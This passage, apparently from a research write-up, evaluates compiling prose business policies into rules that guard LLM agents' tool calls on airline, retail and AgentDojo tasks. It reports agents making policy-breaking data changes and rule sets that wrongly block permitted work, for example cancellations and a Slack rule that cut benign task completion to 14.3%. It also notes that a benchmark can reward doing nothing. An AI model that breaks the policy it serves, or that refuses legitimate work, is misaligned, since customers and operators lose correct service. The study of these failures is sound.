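- **Agreement.** A language model judges recorded tool calls against the prose policy, and the pipeline revises the rules until they give the same verdicts or someone finds that the judge was wrong.

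The team translated the airline policy five times, using recordings from ten tasks, and all five translations reached full agreement with the judge. The team then tested each translation on three other tasks, with five runs per task. Agents completed 14, 15, 15, 13 and 10 of the 15 runs under the five translations, compared with all 15 under hand-written rules.

Seven of the eight failures came from one task, where the rules blocked a cancellation that the policy allows. The translations' main fault was requiring an accepted reason, such as illness, for every cancellation. In the policy, the reason matters only if the customer is relying on travel insurance. Palumbo and colleagues traced the failure of their agreement test to the recordings. In the run they examined, the judge had rejected all three recorded attempts to cancel, so a rule that forbade every cancellation would have matched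 the judge's decisions perfectly.

More recordings of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The test needed at least one permitted cancellation for each way of qualifying, such as a booking made within the last 24 hours or a flight the airline had cancelled. Someone who knows the policy can add these cases to the list of requests the rules must permit.

### How agents perform under compiled rules

Yu's team ran the same open model as the agent, with and without the compiled rules, on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. A "change" here is any tool call that alters the company's data, and the hand-written rules determine what counts as a violation:

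| | Airline, no rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Runs completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The differences in completed runs could be due to chance in both domains. The gain in consistency is clearer, as the estimated chance that the airline agent completes the same task in all three attempts rose from 23.0% to 37.0%. Blocking a wrongful change often helps the agent succeed because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one.

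This also means that an agent can score well by changing very little. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, the same airline rules raised the share of completed runs from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the number of changes fell from 413 to 28. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs therefore changed nothing, so the correct outcome in many of these tasks must be to leave the data alone. Rules that blocked every change would also score well on those tasks. The retail results are better evidence that the rules work selectively, because the agent made almost as many changes as before and far fewer of them broke the policy.

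The number of wrongly blocked calls depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. The compiled rules would have refused 109 calls in successful runs without enforcement. A language model judge rated 57 of these calls permissible. For 48 of the 57, the disagreement was over whether one "yes" covers several changes. For the other nine, the transcripts supported the refusal in six cases and the judge's rating in three. Those three were all cabin changes, and the team found a fourth wrongly refused cabin change that the judge had missed. Only a few of the 109 refusals were wrong if every change needs its own confirmation, but nearly half were wrong if one confirmation can cover a group of changes.

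The violation counts depend on the hand-written rules in the same way. When Yu and colleagues audited those rules, they found two gaps in the retail set, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Adding rules for these cases raised the measured violation rate with enforcement from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

Palumbo and colleagues ran τ²-bench with three stronger commercial models and hand-written Datalog rules. The average completion rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The airline gain came mostly from GPT-5.2, which went from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed 52 of those 68, so agents can often recover from a refusal. However, the team treats blocked calls as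 attempted violations and doesn't count wrong refusals separately.

Enforcing rules blocks much more legitimate work when that work resembles the behaviour the rules forbid. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu's team wrote and compiled its own. A central rule for the tests in Slack, a workplace messaging service, blocks messages and other changes unless the user has named the target. The rules stopped every attack, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 90.5% to 14.3%, because ordinary tasks often require the agent to find the right channel or person by reading. A refund agent with a similar rule would turn away a customer who asks for a refund on "my last order" without giving the order number.
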